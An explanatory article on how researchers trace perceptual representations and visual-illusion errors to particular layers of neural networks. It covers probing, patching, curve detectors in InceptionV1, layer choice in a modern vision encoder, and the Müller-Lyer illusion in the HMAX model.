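# Which layers of a neural network produce perceptual representations and their errors

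## How a perceptual error is traced to a layer

Simultaneous brightness contrast is a visual illusion in which a grey patch on a dark background looks lighter than an identical patch on a light background. Different visual illusions arise at different stages of visual processing. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, trace Mach bands, which exaggerate the contrast along an edge, to the retina. They trace the Zöllner illusion, in which parallel lines seem to tilt, to neurons that respond to orientation. They trace the Ponzo illusion, in which converging rails make one of two equal bars look longer, to later stages that combine cues to depth and size.

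Artificial neural networks make some errors of the same kind, even when they were trained only to recognise objects in photographs. Such a network receives the two grey patches as equal numbers, so if it treats one as lighter, some step between input and output made them differ. To understand the error, a researcher has to find that step. It may be in the first filters that the image passes through, or much later. A model that answers in words could represent the greys as equal and still say that one is lighter, because its training text described the figure or because questions of that form usually have that answer.

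### Layers, activations and training

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies numbers from the layer before by weights, adds up the products and usually puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation, and a layer's activations together are its representation of the input. For example, an image might contain two identical grey patches, one on a dark background and one on a light background. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, both patches have the value 0.5, and the backgrounds have the values 0.2 and 0.8. A first-layer unit that takes the value at the centre of its region and subtracts half the value of the surround gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for the patch on the dark background and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the patch on the light background. The patches therefore differ after one layer, and the higher value belongs to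 the patch on the dark background, which people also report as brighter.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every place in the image. A unit in an early layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels, and units in deeper layers depend on larger areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and turns each tile into a vector, called a token. For every token, each attention head in a layer computes how much to take from each of the other tokens and adds the weighted mixture to that token's vector. A distant background can therefore influence a grey patch in the first layer of a transformer, but only after several layers in a CNN.

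Training adjusts a network's weights to suit a task. A classifier learns to give photographs the right labels. A denoising network learns to remove random noise that has been added to images. Diffusion models, which generate images, learn this way. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images to captions by adjusting its image encoder and text encoder together until a picture and its own caption received similar vectors. None of these tasks involves comparing two grey patches, so a brightness illusion in such a network is a by-product of learning something else.

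In a vision-language model (VLM), an image is processed by three components, as *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes. An image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the image into vectors. A connector, usually one linear layer, projects those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model, also a transformer, receives the projected vectors together with the question and produces the answer one token at a time.

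### Methods that read a layer

The most common tool is the linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher runs many images with a known property through the network, saves the activations h of one layer, and fits a weighted sum, w·h + b, that predicts the property, leaving the network's own weights unchanged. The accuracy on images not used for fitting shows how well a linear formula can recover the property from that layer. Repeating this for every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth.

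In the grey-patch example, the training images determine what the probe measures. On a neutral background of 0.5, the unit described above outputs the patch's value minus 0.25, so a probe trained only on neutral backgrounds learns to add 0.25. On the illusion, it then outputs 0.65 and 0.35 for the two patches, which is the contrast error. Now suppose the layer also contains a unit that responds only to the background, and the probe is fitted on patches over many backgrounds. This probe learns to add half the background value and outputs 0.5 for both patches, which is the veridical (physically correct) value. Because the same layer can give either result, a claim that a layer "has" an illusion means little without knowing how the probe was fitted.

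A probe's score also needs a baseline for comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several. Researchers can probe a copy of the network with random weights, from which probes still recover a good deal of information. They can also train the probe on random labels, which it can reproduce only by memorising them, and subtract its score on this task from its score on the real one. Non-linear probes tend to do well on both tasks, which is one reason to prefer linear ones. Even with good controls, a probe finds only the property that someone thought to look for. A linear probe's failure also does not show that the property is absent, since the layer may hold it in a form that no linear formula can extract.

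Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares representations without fitting a formula. The researcher shows a network N stimuli, computes how far apart each pair's activations are in a given layer, and enters the distances in an N × N table. The researcher then tests how well this table agrees with a second one, built from another layer, a brain recording, human judgements, or the physical measurements of the stimuli. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the table as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. Because only the pattern of distances matters, the two systems need not have the same number of units. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, cities of very different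 size.

For the brightness illusion, RSA would test whether a layer places close together the patches that have equal luminance or the patches that look equally bright to people. But the table combines everything the layer responds to. A dark and a light background differ far more than the two greys appear to, so the background difference can obscure the apparent difference between the greys. Agreement between two tables is also a correlation, so it does not show whether the network's output depends on the structure they share.

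The logit lens applies to networks whose last step scores a list of words, such as language models. It applies that step to a vector from a middle layer. In a language model, the step multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to score every word in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower: at layer 20, the vector at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. In a VLM, the same procedure can show whether "equal" or "left" ranks first at each layer of the language model. The result is an approximation, because later layers may overwrite the word that ranks first at layer 10, and information the answer depends on may never appear as a top-ranked word. The lens also doesn't show what happened in the vision encoder before the image reached the language model.

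### Methods that change a layer

In ablation, researchers switch off chosen units and record what changes downstream. In the grey-patch example, they would set the units that subtract the surround to zero and check whether the output still differs between the patches. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, think it slightly more principled to replace each unit's value with its average over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

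Ablation removes everything the units carry, including information unrelated to the illusion, and can push the network into states that never occurred in training. Other parts of the network may also make up for the loss. In some language models, a backup attention head takes over when researchers disable the usual one, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked attention in three VLMs with CLIP-based encoders so that image tokens could draw less on one another, and the language model largely recovered the performance. A small change after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the units do little in the intact network.

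Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations with others from a real input. The researcher picks two inputs, a source and a destination, that differ in one respect. The researcher runs the source and saves its activations, then runs the destination with selected activations overwritten by the saved ones, and checks whether the output moves towards the source's output. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the source is "The Louvre is in" and the destination is "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from "Rome" to "Paris", the overwritten activations carry the identity of the landmark, since the language and the fact that the sentences concern a location stay constant, as does everything else they share. For the illusion, the source can be a control image with the same two patches on one uniform background.

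Inserting activations from the illusion run into the control run tests whether they are sufficient to produce the illusion, while replacing them in the illusion run with control activations tests whether they are necessary. An experiment that swaps in only one direction can miss part of the mechanism. Suppose the illusion requires two signals together, one for the edge of the patch and one for the background. Inserting either signal alone will not create the illusion, but replacing either one will abolish it. If each signal is enough by itself, inserting either one will create the illusion, but replacing only one will not remove it.

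In a network that runs strictly from layer to layer, replacing the complete state of any layer is uninformative, because later layers have no other input and must reproduce the source answer. Patching localises an effect only when it replaces part of the state, such as one token or one head. The result applies to the difference between the two chosen inputs and may not hold for others. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), based on tests of models with up to six billion parameters, reports that the choice of corrupted input and of the measure of success can change which components appear to matter.

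### Encoded, used, and the layer responsible

Probes, RSA and the logit lens help show whether a property is encoded in a layer, meaning that someone can read it from there. Ablation and patching help show whether the property is used, meaning that changing it there changes later processing or the output. Properties are often encoded in a layer without being used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a layer can hold "leftover" information that no later computation uses.

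*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied a language model that had to infer its conversation partner's expertise, and found that this information was most readable at layer 8 but began to have a causal effect only near layer 36. That result rests on one model and 28 synthetic conversations, so the layer numbers will probably not carry over, but VLMs show a similar order. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou,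 Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three models on twelve benchmarks and could read the visual evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers of the language model, but only swaps in the late layers changed the answer.

A vision encoder can also capture information that the model's answer doesn't reflect. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) took 83 cases in which altering the image hardly changed a VLM's answer, and trained probes on the vision encoders of six models to tell altered images from originals. The probes were right 72 to 79 percent of the time. The paper subtracts the rate at which answers changed from this accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. That gap overstates the difference, because guessing would score 0.5 on an even mix of altered and original images. Still, the encoders register the alteration, while the answers mostly don't reflect it.

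Even for a property that the network uses, the layer where an error first appears may not be the layer that causes it. For example, layer 2 might exaggerate the edge between patch and background, and layer 3 might spread the edge signal across the patch. A probe at the centre of the patch would find no error until layer 3, but switching off the exaggeration in layer 2 would remove the error. Linear probes can also detect a property much later than the layer where it first appears, because early layers can encode it in a nonlinear form that these probes can't pick up. Alain and Bengio saw linear separability rise steadily with depth.

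Another reason patching is biased towards late layers is that an activation in layer 20 carries the results of the nineteen layers before it. Inserting that activation may reproduce the whole effect even if layer 3 did the work. Path patching, which alters only the connection between two chosen components, can separate the contributions of the two layers. The search also has to cover different parts of the image, as well as different layers. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) found that the image tokens with the most influence on a VLM's answer often lay outside the region the question was about. An experimenter who replaces only the activations of tokens over the grey patches may therefore miss the cause.

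### Errors of processing, inference and recall

An error traced to a layer may still be either stimulus-driven or inferential. A stimulus-driven error arises as the network processes the input, and it follows the inducing elements, the parts of the figure that cause the illusion. For example, if two grey patches appear different because of their backgrounds, swapping the backgrounds reverses the apparent difference, even in an arrangement the network has never encountered. An inferential error comes from learned expectations, knowledge or answering habits, even though the network has represented the evidence correctly. One type is a recall error, in which the model recognises a famous figure and repeats what people usually say about it. Recall is hard to rule out with classic illusions because the internet holds countless explanations of them, as Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) point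 out in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*.

Psychologists have long drawn a related line. Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, sorted illusions by appearance, into ambiguities, distortions, paradoxes and fictions, and also by cause. He named four causes:

- Optics: something disturbs the light before it reaches the eye, as in a mirage.
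- Signals: the nervous system distorts the sensory signal. His example is the café wall, in which parallel lines between staggered rows of tiles look like wedges. The effect depends on brightness and disappears when the lines are lighter than the light tiles or darker than the dark ones.
- Rules: the brain applies general knowledge about scenes where it does not fit. Gregory put the Müller-Lyer illusion here, in which fins at the ends make two equal lines look unequal. He held that the fins act like corners in perspective and trigger a correction for distance.
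- Objects: knowledge of a particular kind of thing overrides the signal, as when a hollow mask looks like a normal, convex face.

A network that receives a digital image has essentially no optics, and Gregory's signal errors correspond well to stimulus-driven ones. The correspondence fails for the Müller-Lyer illusion, which he classed as cognitive. The illusion depends on the fins and appears in any newly drawn version, so by the definitions above it could be stimulus-driven. Recall errors have no clear place in his scheme either. He stressed that people still see an illusion when they know it is one, and concluded that perceptual and conceptual knowledge are largely separate. In a recall error, however, conceptual knowledge replaces information from the picture.

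Gregory called his attributions tentative. In *Perceptual illusions*, Wenderoth (1992) had already criticized an earlier version of his classification because labels such as "top down" and "cognitive" can hinder the search for an explanation. The Bayesian account of illusions shows why this warning also applies to neural networks.

### Priors inside perception

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, built a model of motion perception on two assumptions: measurements of local motion are noisy, and slow motion is more common than fast. The model combines the two by Bayes' rule, which multiplies how well each possible velocity fits the measurements by how probable that velocity was beforehand, its prior probability. For motion along one line, their equation for the best estimate reduces to

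v* = v · S / (S + k)

where v is the true speed, S grows with the square of the image's contrast, and k is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. With k = 1, an image with S = 9 yields nine tenths of the true speed. Cut the contrast to a third, and S falls to 1 and the estimate to half the true speed.

People do see low-contrast patterns as slower. The two-dimensional version also predicts that a narrow rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast and diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both. The fit is impressive for a model with one free parameter, and varying that parameter over two orders of magnitude did not change the qualitative predictions for the rhombuses. But there was no direct evidence for the prior itself, which was proposed as sufficient to account for much of the data. In a commentary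 in the same issue, Wilson Geisler wrote that what look like quirks of an imprecise mechanism may be what we should expect of a rational perceptual system.

The constant k makes the error hard to localise, because the formula goes straight from image to estimate and a network could store k in the weights of an early layer. No layer would then compute the correct speed, so no later stage could apply an expectation to it. The resulting error follows the stimulus, appears in unfamiliar figures and begins early, so it passes every test for a stimulus-driven error. It is also an inference in the sense of Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist who described perception as unconscious inference from sensory data and past experience. "Inferential" can therefore mean a prior inside perception or a judgement that comes after it, and only the judgement fits the narrower definition of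 an inferential error, which requires correctly represented evidence. Researchers can use the localisation methods to distinguish the two, within the limits already described.

| Test | Expected result for a prior inside perception | Expected result for a later judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe fitted on control images | The reading shifts from an early layer onward | The reading stays veridical through the vision encoder |
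| RSA | Early layers group stimuli by appearance | Layers group stimuli by physical value until late in the network |
| Logit lens | The wrong answer leads as soon as any answer does | The right answer leads in middle layers and then loses its lead |
| Ablation or activation patching | Changing early units removes the error | Changing late units removes the error and leaves the encoder's reading as it was |

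These tests do not show whether an early shift comes from a learned prior or from a filter that happens to have the same effect. If it comes from a prior, the error should grow when lower contrast or added noise makes the evidence less reliable. Some filters also behave differently at low contrast, so a stricter test is to retrain the network on images with different statistics, which should change an error that comes from a learned prior. Separating recall from other late judgements requires behavioural measures, such as testing the network on altered copies of famous figures for which the usual answer is false.

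## How recognition networks build curves and objects

Curve detection in InceptionV1 is one of the most closely studied representations in any vision network. Google researchers introduced this convolutional network in 2014 and trained it to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The labels name dog breeds, vehicles and household objects, never curves, yet some of the network's units respond to curved lines at particular angles. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of these units for months, though they had expected to understand them in a week. Few studies trace a property so completely from the pixels to the units that use it, although the network is old and small by current standards and later methods have corrected part of their account.

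### From edges to curves

The ten units are in the network's fifth layer, called 3b. Curves take shape gradually in the layers before it and become parts of other shapes in the layer after it:

- **Layer 1:** Most units respond to a contrast between two colours or to a short edge or stripe at one angle. The edge units are known as Gabor filters.
- **Layer 2:** Units respond to edges more selectively. A line at right angles to the edge, detected in layer 1, suppresses them.
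- **Layer 3:** Some units respond to several small curves nested inside one another, others to a line with short lines sticking out of it like the teeth of a comb. They also respond weakly to the same curve turned by 180 degrees, which the researchers call an echo.
- **Layer 4 (3a):** Units respond to single curves, still with echoes.
- **Layer 5 (3b):** The ten curve detectors respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own angle, and the echoes are gone.
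- **Layer 6 (4a):** Units respond to spirals, object boundaries and three-dimensional shapes.

One unit in layer 4a is hard to classify. It seems to respond to curves that face upwards, with unexplained responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, so *Curve Detectors* classes it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. The paper describes this as a judgement call, because layer 4a is where the network starts to shift from abstract shapes to objects.

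### Testing what a unit detects

*Curve Detectors* relies heavily on feature visualisation, a method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe in *Feature Visualization*. The researcher starts with an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. For the ten units in 3b, this procedure always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded it for making varied images. Every pattern in the image is there because it raised the activation, so this shows that curves themselves activate the unit, and not just something that tends to accompany them.

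An image made this way is more extreme than any photograph, however, and the unit might also respond weakly to something quite different. To check, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image samples by hand into four categories, without seeing how strongly each one activated unit 379. The categories were curves at the unit's angle, imperfect curves, no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves. But the unit was active in only about 11 percent of cases, mostly weakly, and he had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly.

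The researchers then weighted each activation level by how often it occurred, to estimate its contribution to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. To support this explanation, they multiplied the activations in 3a by the weights leading to unit 379 and used feature visualisation to turn the result into a picture. Many of the pictures showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also begun to see afterimages and found it hard to tell faint curves from illusory ones. This check is partly circular, though, because the units in 3a that feed the detector mostly respond to lines and curves themselves. A picture assembled from them will tend to contain curves whatever the photograph shows.

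Tuning curves give firmer evidence. A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one property of the stimulus, and the companion article *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that it is a standard method in neuroscience. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, its response fell on both sides of its preferred angle, and the detector for the next angle responded instead. They also drew artificial curves to vary angle and radius separately. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The units responded to a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. Two straight lines meeting at a corner activated them most when the corner was closest to the preferred curve, and rounding the corner raised the response further.

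In the same drawings, barely visible changes in angle or radius could move a unit's activation by several standard deviations. A unit can therefore respond to the right property and still be unreliable on a particular image. Similar fragility appeared as early as layer 2.

### Reading the weights and rewriting them

These tests don't show how the unit computes its response. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the weights between layers 3a and 3b to find out. The weights from one early curve unit to one curve detector form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each position in the image region the detector covers. When the two units are tuned to the same angle, the large positive weights lie along the curve, so the detector is active when the early unit responds to a piece of the right curve at each point along the arc.

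Weights can also remove an echo, a unit's weaker response to the opposite curve. Suppose one early unit outputs 10 for an upward curve and 3 for a downward one, and a second early unit does the reverse. A later unit that subtracts the second output from the first gets 10 − 3 = 7 for an upward curve and 3 − 10 = −7 for a downward one. InceptionV1 replaces negative sums with zero, so the later unit responds only to the upward curve. *Curve Detectors* reports the same pattern in the real detector, whose most negative values before this replacement come from curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred angle.

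In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by writing a curve-detecting network by hand. They set the weights of several layers according to their account of how edges become lines and lines become curves, without copying the trained weights. When shown the same drawings, the hand-written and original units responded in roughly the same way across a range of angles and radii. This is a demanding test, since an explanation that left out an essential step would not produce a working detector.

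The copy matched the original on drawn curves but was less robust to changes of colour and texture, which suggests that some of the trained weights deal with those changes. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. A working copy also doesn't prove that InceptionV1 gets its result only in this way. The weights leading out of 3b show that curve detectors feed units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, in positions that make geometrical sense. An ablation would be needed to determine how much the network's final classification depends on the curve detectors.

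### What sparse features corrected

*Zoom In* describes the curve detectors as covering the full 360 degrees of orientation, but the tuning curves in *Curve Detectors* show two large gaps. The article partly attributes these gaps to "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different angles. Both the gaps and the double units turned out to occur because a network can represent more features than it has units.

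For example, suppose a layer has two units, A and B. A curve that opens upwards activates only A, one that opens to the right activates only B, and one that opens to the left activates both. Each unit seems to have no clear meaning by itself because it responds to two different curves, and no unit responds only to left-opening curves. But the two activations together distinguish all three curves, as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Researchers call this superposition. It works as long as few features occur at once. If an up-opening and a right-opening curve appeared in the same place, they would also give (1, 1), and later layers could not tell them from a left-opening one.

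A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such features. It approximates the activations x at one position in the image as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction (a fixed combination of units) and each f is the strength of one feature in this image. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises large strengths, so that most of them are zero for any given image. The list of features can be several times longer than the list of units.

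Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers and repeated the tests with drawn curves. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several gaps by responding to angles at which no single unit did. One double curve unit separated mainly into three features: a curve at one angle, a curve at the other, and a remaining double curve. When Gorton raised the penalty on large strengths, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. This suggests that the double feature was a by-product of the method, and it shows that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents the findings as early examples, not a systematic survey.

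From 3a onwards, InceptionV1 computes each layer in parallel branches with filters of different sizes and then joins their outputs. Earlier work had found the curve detectors in the 5 × 5 branch of 3b, and Gorton at first trained on that branch alone. When Gorton trained on all the branches together, no feature belonged entirely to the 5 × 5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated there, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in that branch. Ablating the ten known units, or the whole branch, would therefore leave some of the network's information about curves in place.

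### From shapes towards animals

Units in later layers are harder to interpret. *Zoom In* reports a unit that responds to dog heads in any pose, but also one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, so reading the weights no longer explains much.

Sparse features allow researchers to follow the sequence a little further. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied sparse autoencoders that keep only the 32 strongest features at each position to the five layers from 4a to 4e. In the 5 × 5 branches, features in 4a mostly responded to complex shapes, and those in 4b responded to animals in a certain pose or part of the picture. Features in 4c were a mixture, and those in 4d and 4e tended to respond to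 particular kinds of animal.

Bozoukov also traced one path by ablation. He switched off the activations most closely related to a feature, found the place in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the feature that best matched it. Two features in 4b, for animals facing left and animals facing right, led to one in 4c for animal faces. That feature led to three in 4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The path fits the idea that a network first records pose and then combines views of the same thing. But it is much weaker evidence than the work on curves, because Bozoukov gives selected examples, the ablation removes more than the target feature, and nobody has rebuilt the path by hand.

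### The best layer of a modern vision encoder

For networks with billions of weights, researchers more often assess a whole layer by how useful it is for a task. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for a vision encoder they built at Meta. Its largest version is a transformer with 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters. Like CLIP, it learned to match pictures to captions, first from 5.4 billion images with text and then from 22 million videos as well.

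The researchers froze the encoder and passed the vectors from one layer to a readout, a separate system that performed a task. They repeated this for other layers. The readout differed by task. For questions about images, it was a language model with a trained connector. For depth, it was a trained decoder that estimated the distance of every point in the picture. The tracking readout needed no training and followed an object through a video by matching each token to the most similar tokens in other frames.

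The table compares Perception Encoder with AIMv2, which learned by generating captions and image content, and DINOv2, which learned from images without text. The last row shows Perception Encoder after the spatial tuning described below. Each cell gives the best score, the layer that produced it, and the last layer's score. Higher scores are better for tracking and for segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category, while lower scores are better for depth error.

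| Encoder (layers) | Tracking | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder (50) | 56.8 at layer 32; last 42.8 | 41.5 at layer 44; last 38.6 | 0.249 at layer 39; last 0.309 |
| AIMv2-3B (24) | 54.7 at layer 13; last 29.3 | 41.6 at layer 20; last 31.9 | 0.311 at layer 16; last 0.326 |
| DINOv2-g (40) | 58.5 at layer 40; last 58.5 | 48.7 at layer 37; last 48.4 | 0.279 at layer 27; last 0.290 |
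| Perception Encoder, spatially tuned (50) | 61.5 at layer 50; last 61.5 | 49.3 at layer 49; last 48.9 | 0.262 at layer 46; last 0.275 |

Before tuning, Perception Encoder had the lowest depth error of the three at its best layer, although matching pictures to captions does not require estimating distance. By the last layer, its depth error had risen by about a quarter and its tracking score had fallen 14 points.

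Later layers worked better for language tasks, though the benefit varied by task. Bolya and colleagues connected a language model to layer 41, 47 or 50 and trained the encoder further each time. Layer 47 had the best average score. Most of its advantage over layer 50, the last layer, came from questions about documents, charts and diagrams, where it scored 65.9 against 56.6. Scores on general questions about images hardly differed (76.6 against 76.5), and layer 50 produced slightly better captions (116.7 against 115.7 on a measure of agreement with human captions). The claim in the paper's subtitle that the best visual embeddings "are not at the output of the network" is therefore too broad to cover captioning, the task closest to the encoder's original training.

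Bolya and colleagues attribute the early peak in tracking to a change in attention. Up to layer 32, each token attends mainly to its neighbours. From layer 33, all tokens attend to a few background tokens, which seem to collect information about the whole picture. This helps the network match the picture to a caption, but it makes tokens from different objects harder to tell apart by similarity alone. A trained depth decoder can use the collected information, so depth peaks later. The timing fits this explanation well, but the evidence consists of attention maps. A direct test would be to block attention to those background tokens and check whether tracking in the later layers recovers.

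The training procedure also affects which layer is best. In a 24-layer version, the researchers changed the procedure one step at a time and measured how well each layer supported object detection. Together, the changes improved the best layer by almost 10 points. The last layer stopped improving after the first change, which gradually increased image resolution during training. A new way of merging the tokens into one vector moved the best layer deeper. Larger batches and a different optimiser, which help the encoder match captions, did not improve detection.

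### Moving useful features to the output

Most systems read an encoder's last layer, so Bolya and colleagues tuned the encoder to make good features available there. For language, they removed the last three layers, connected layer 47 to a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained the whole system to predict text about 70 million images and videos, and then detached the encoder. The tuned encoder's last layer was its best for every type of language task, including locating an object from a description. The tuning data did not contain that task, so the tuning probably made existing information easier to use rather than teaching the skill from scratch.

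Tuning also improved the encoder beyond what its best middle layer already provided. With a different language model of 8 billion parameters, the average score on documents, charts and diagrams rose from 60.8 using the untuned encoder's best middle layer to 72.4 after tuning. The gain persisted with a language model from another developer, so it did not depend on the model used in tuning.

For spatial tasks, the last layer was trained to match two targets. The first was a frozen copy of the encoder's own layer 41 from before tuning, which carries information about what things are. The second came from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines the object at a given point. The researchers used it to generate outlines at 1,024 points in a grid, then trained the encoder to reproduce which parts of the picture belonged together. Matching layer 41 alone improved detection, depth and segmentation but left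 tracking weak. Matching SAM's outlines alone improved tracking but made the other tasks worse. With both targets, the last layer improved on all four tasks. However, the table shows that the lowest depth error in any layer rose from 0.249 to 0.262, even though the error at the last layer fell.

Perception Encoder has no single layer that represents space. Tracking and depth estimation are both spatial tasks, but their best layers are seven apart because the tracking readout compares tokens directly, while the depth readout trains a decoder first. On the same tracking test, DINOv2 does best at its last layer and AIMv2 near its middle, so the training objective matters as much as a layer's position. The readout also matters for curve detectors, since layer 3b has a complete set of curve angles only if the readout can combine units. A claim that a layer represents a property is therefore complete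 only if it specifies the property, the training objective and the readout. The same applies to claims about errors. If the distance read from an encoder's last layer is wrong, an earlier layer may still hold the correct value, and a vision-language model connected to that layer might not make the mistake.

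## Illusions of length and tilt in layered models

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line whose fins fold back over it (arrowheads) looks shorter than an equally long line whose fins point outwards (arrowtails). The effect is stronger when the fins make a sharper angle with the line. It also occurs when circles or squares replace the fins, and even when only the fins are shown.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Gregory's explanation, misapplied size constancy, is that the fins trigger a correction for distance. People see an object as keeping its size when it moves away, although its image on the retina shrinks, because the visual system scales up whatever seems distant. Arrowtails resemble the far corner of a room and arrowheads resemble the near corner of a box, so on this account the brain takes the line with arrowtails to be further away and enlarges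 it. The "carpentered world" hypothesis adds that people learn these cues from living among rectangular buildings. A related account proposes that, instead of correcting for distance, people rely on the statistics of natural scenes, from which they learn how the length of a line in an image usually relates to the length of its physical source.

The main rival explanation is early filtering. If the visual system relies mostly on coarse detail (low spatial frequencies), the fins and the line blur together, and the blurred figure with arrowtails really is longer. This explanation doesn't require knowledge of depth or experience of buildings.

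Early filters and a lifetime of seeing in depth are hard to separate as causes in people, because every adult has both. But a researcher can choose what a layered model's training images contain.

### How HMAX processes an image

Zeman, Obst and colleagues (2013), in *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition*, used HMAX, a model of the part of the visual cortex that recognises objects. It imitates two kinds of cell that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. A simple cell responds to a preferred pattern in one place, while a complex cell keeps responding when the pattern shifts a little. HMAX alternates simple (S) and complex (C) stages:

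- **Image layer:** HMAX copies a greyscale picture of 256 × 256 pixels at ten sizes, the smallest 54 × 54.
- **S1:** Gabor filters of 11 × 11 pixels respond to edges and lines at 12 orientations, at every position in every copy.
- **C1:** Each unit takes the maximum of the S1 activations for one orientation, over an area 10 units wide and 10 high and over two neighbouring sizes.
- **S2:** Each unit compares a patch of the C1 output with a stored template and responds more strongly the better they match. The templates are patches that the researchers sampled at random from the C1 responses to the training images.
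- **C2:** For each template, a unit keeps only the best match anywhere in the picture, at any size.
- **Classifier:** A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the C2 activations and sorts the picture into one of two categories.

Taking a maximum makes the C stages tolerant of small shifts. If four neighbouring S1 units respond to a line with outputs of 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the C1 unit above them outputs 0.9. It still outputs 0.9 if the line moves slightly and the 0.9 passes to the next unit. By C2 all information about position is gone, so the classifier can use only how well each template matched, and it cannot measure the distance between the two ends of a line.

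Training changes only the templates and the classifier in HMAX, while the filters in S1 stay fixed. HMAX also has no feedback connections. It has no language either, so it cannot repeat a description of the figure, whereas several vision-language models in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) gave their usual answer even when the two lines were missing.

### A length error without natural images

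Zeman and colleagues trained HMAX to classify the top one of two horizontal lines as longer or shorter than the bottom one. In the 450 training images, the lines had crossed fins, which point both inwards and outwards at each end and cause no illusion in people. The researchers varied the length and angle of the fins at random so that the total width of a figure would not indicate the length of its line.

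They then tested HMAX on control images in which the arrows on the top line all pointed left and those on the bottom line all pointed right. Each line therefore had an arrowhead at one end and an arrowtail at the other. With 1,000 templates, HMAX classified 90.3 percent of these images correctly.

In the illusion images, the top line always had arrowtails and the bottom line arrowheads. A system with the human bias should answer "long" more often, which would raise its accuracy on "long" images and lower it on "short" ones. Accuracy on "short" images fell below the control level of 91.5 percent (p = 0.00003). Accuracy on "long" images rose above the control level of 89.2 percent, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

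To measure the error, the researchers varied the difference in length in small steps and found the point of subjective equality (PSE), the difference at which the classifier answers "long" half the time. The PSE was zero for control images. It was −12.5 pixels for illusion images with 40-degree fins, meaning that the line with arrowtails had to be 12.5 pixels shorter for the classifier to treat the two lines as equal. With 20-degree fins the PSE was −41 pixels. Zeman and colleagues calculate from human data that people would show an error of about 47 pixels at that angle, on lines of 120 to 240 pixels. The error in HMAX disappeared with 60-degree fins, although people still see the illusion at angles up to 80 degrees.

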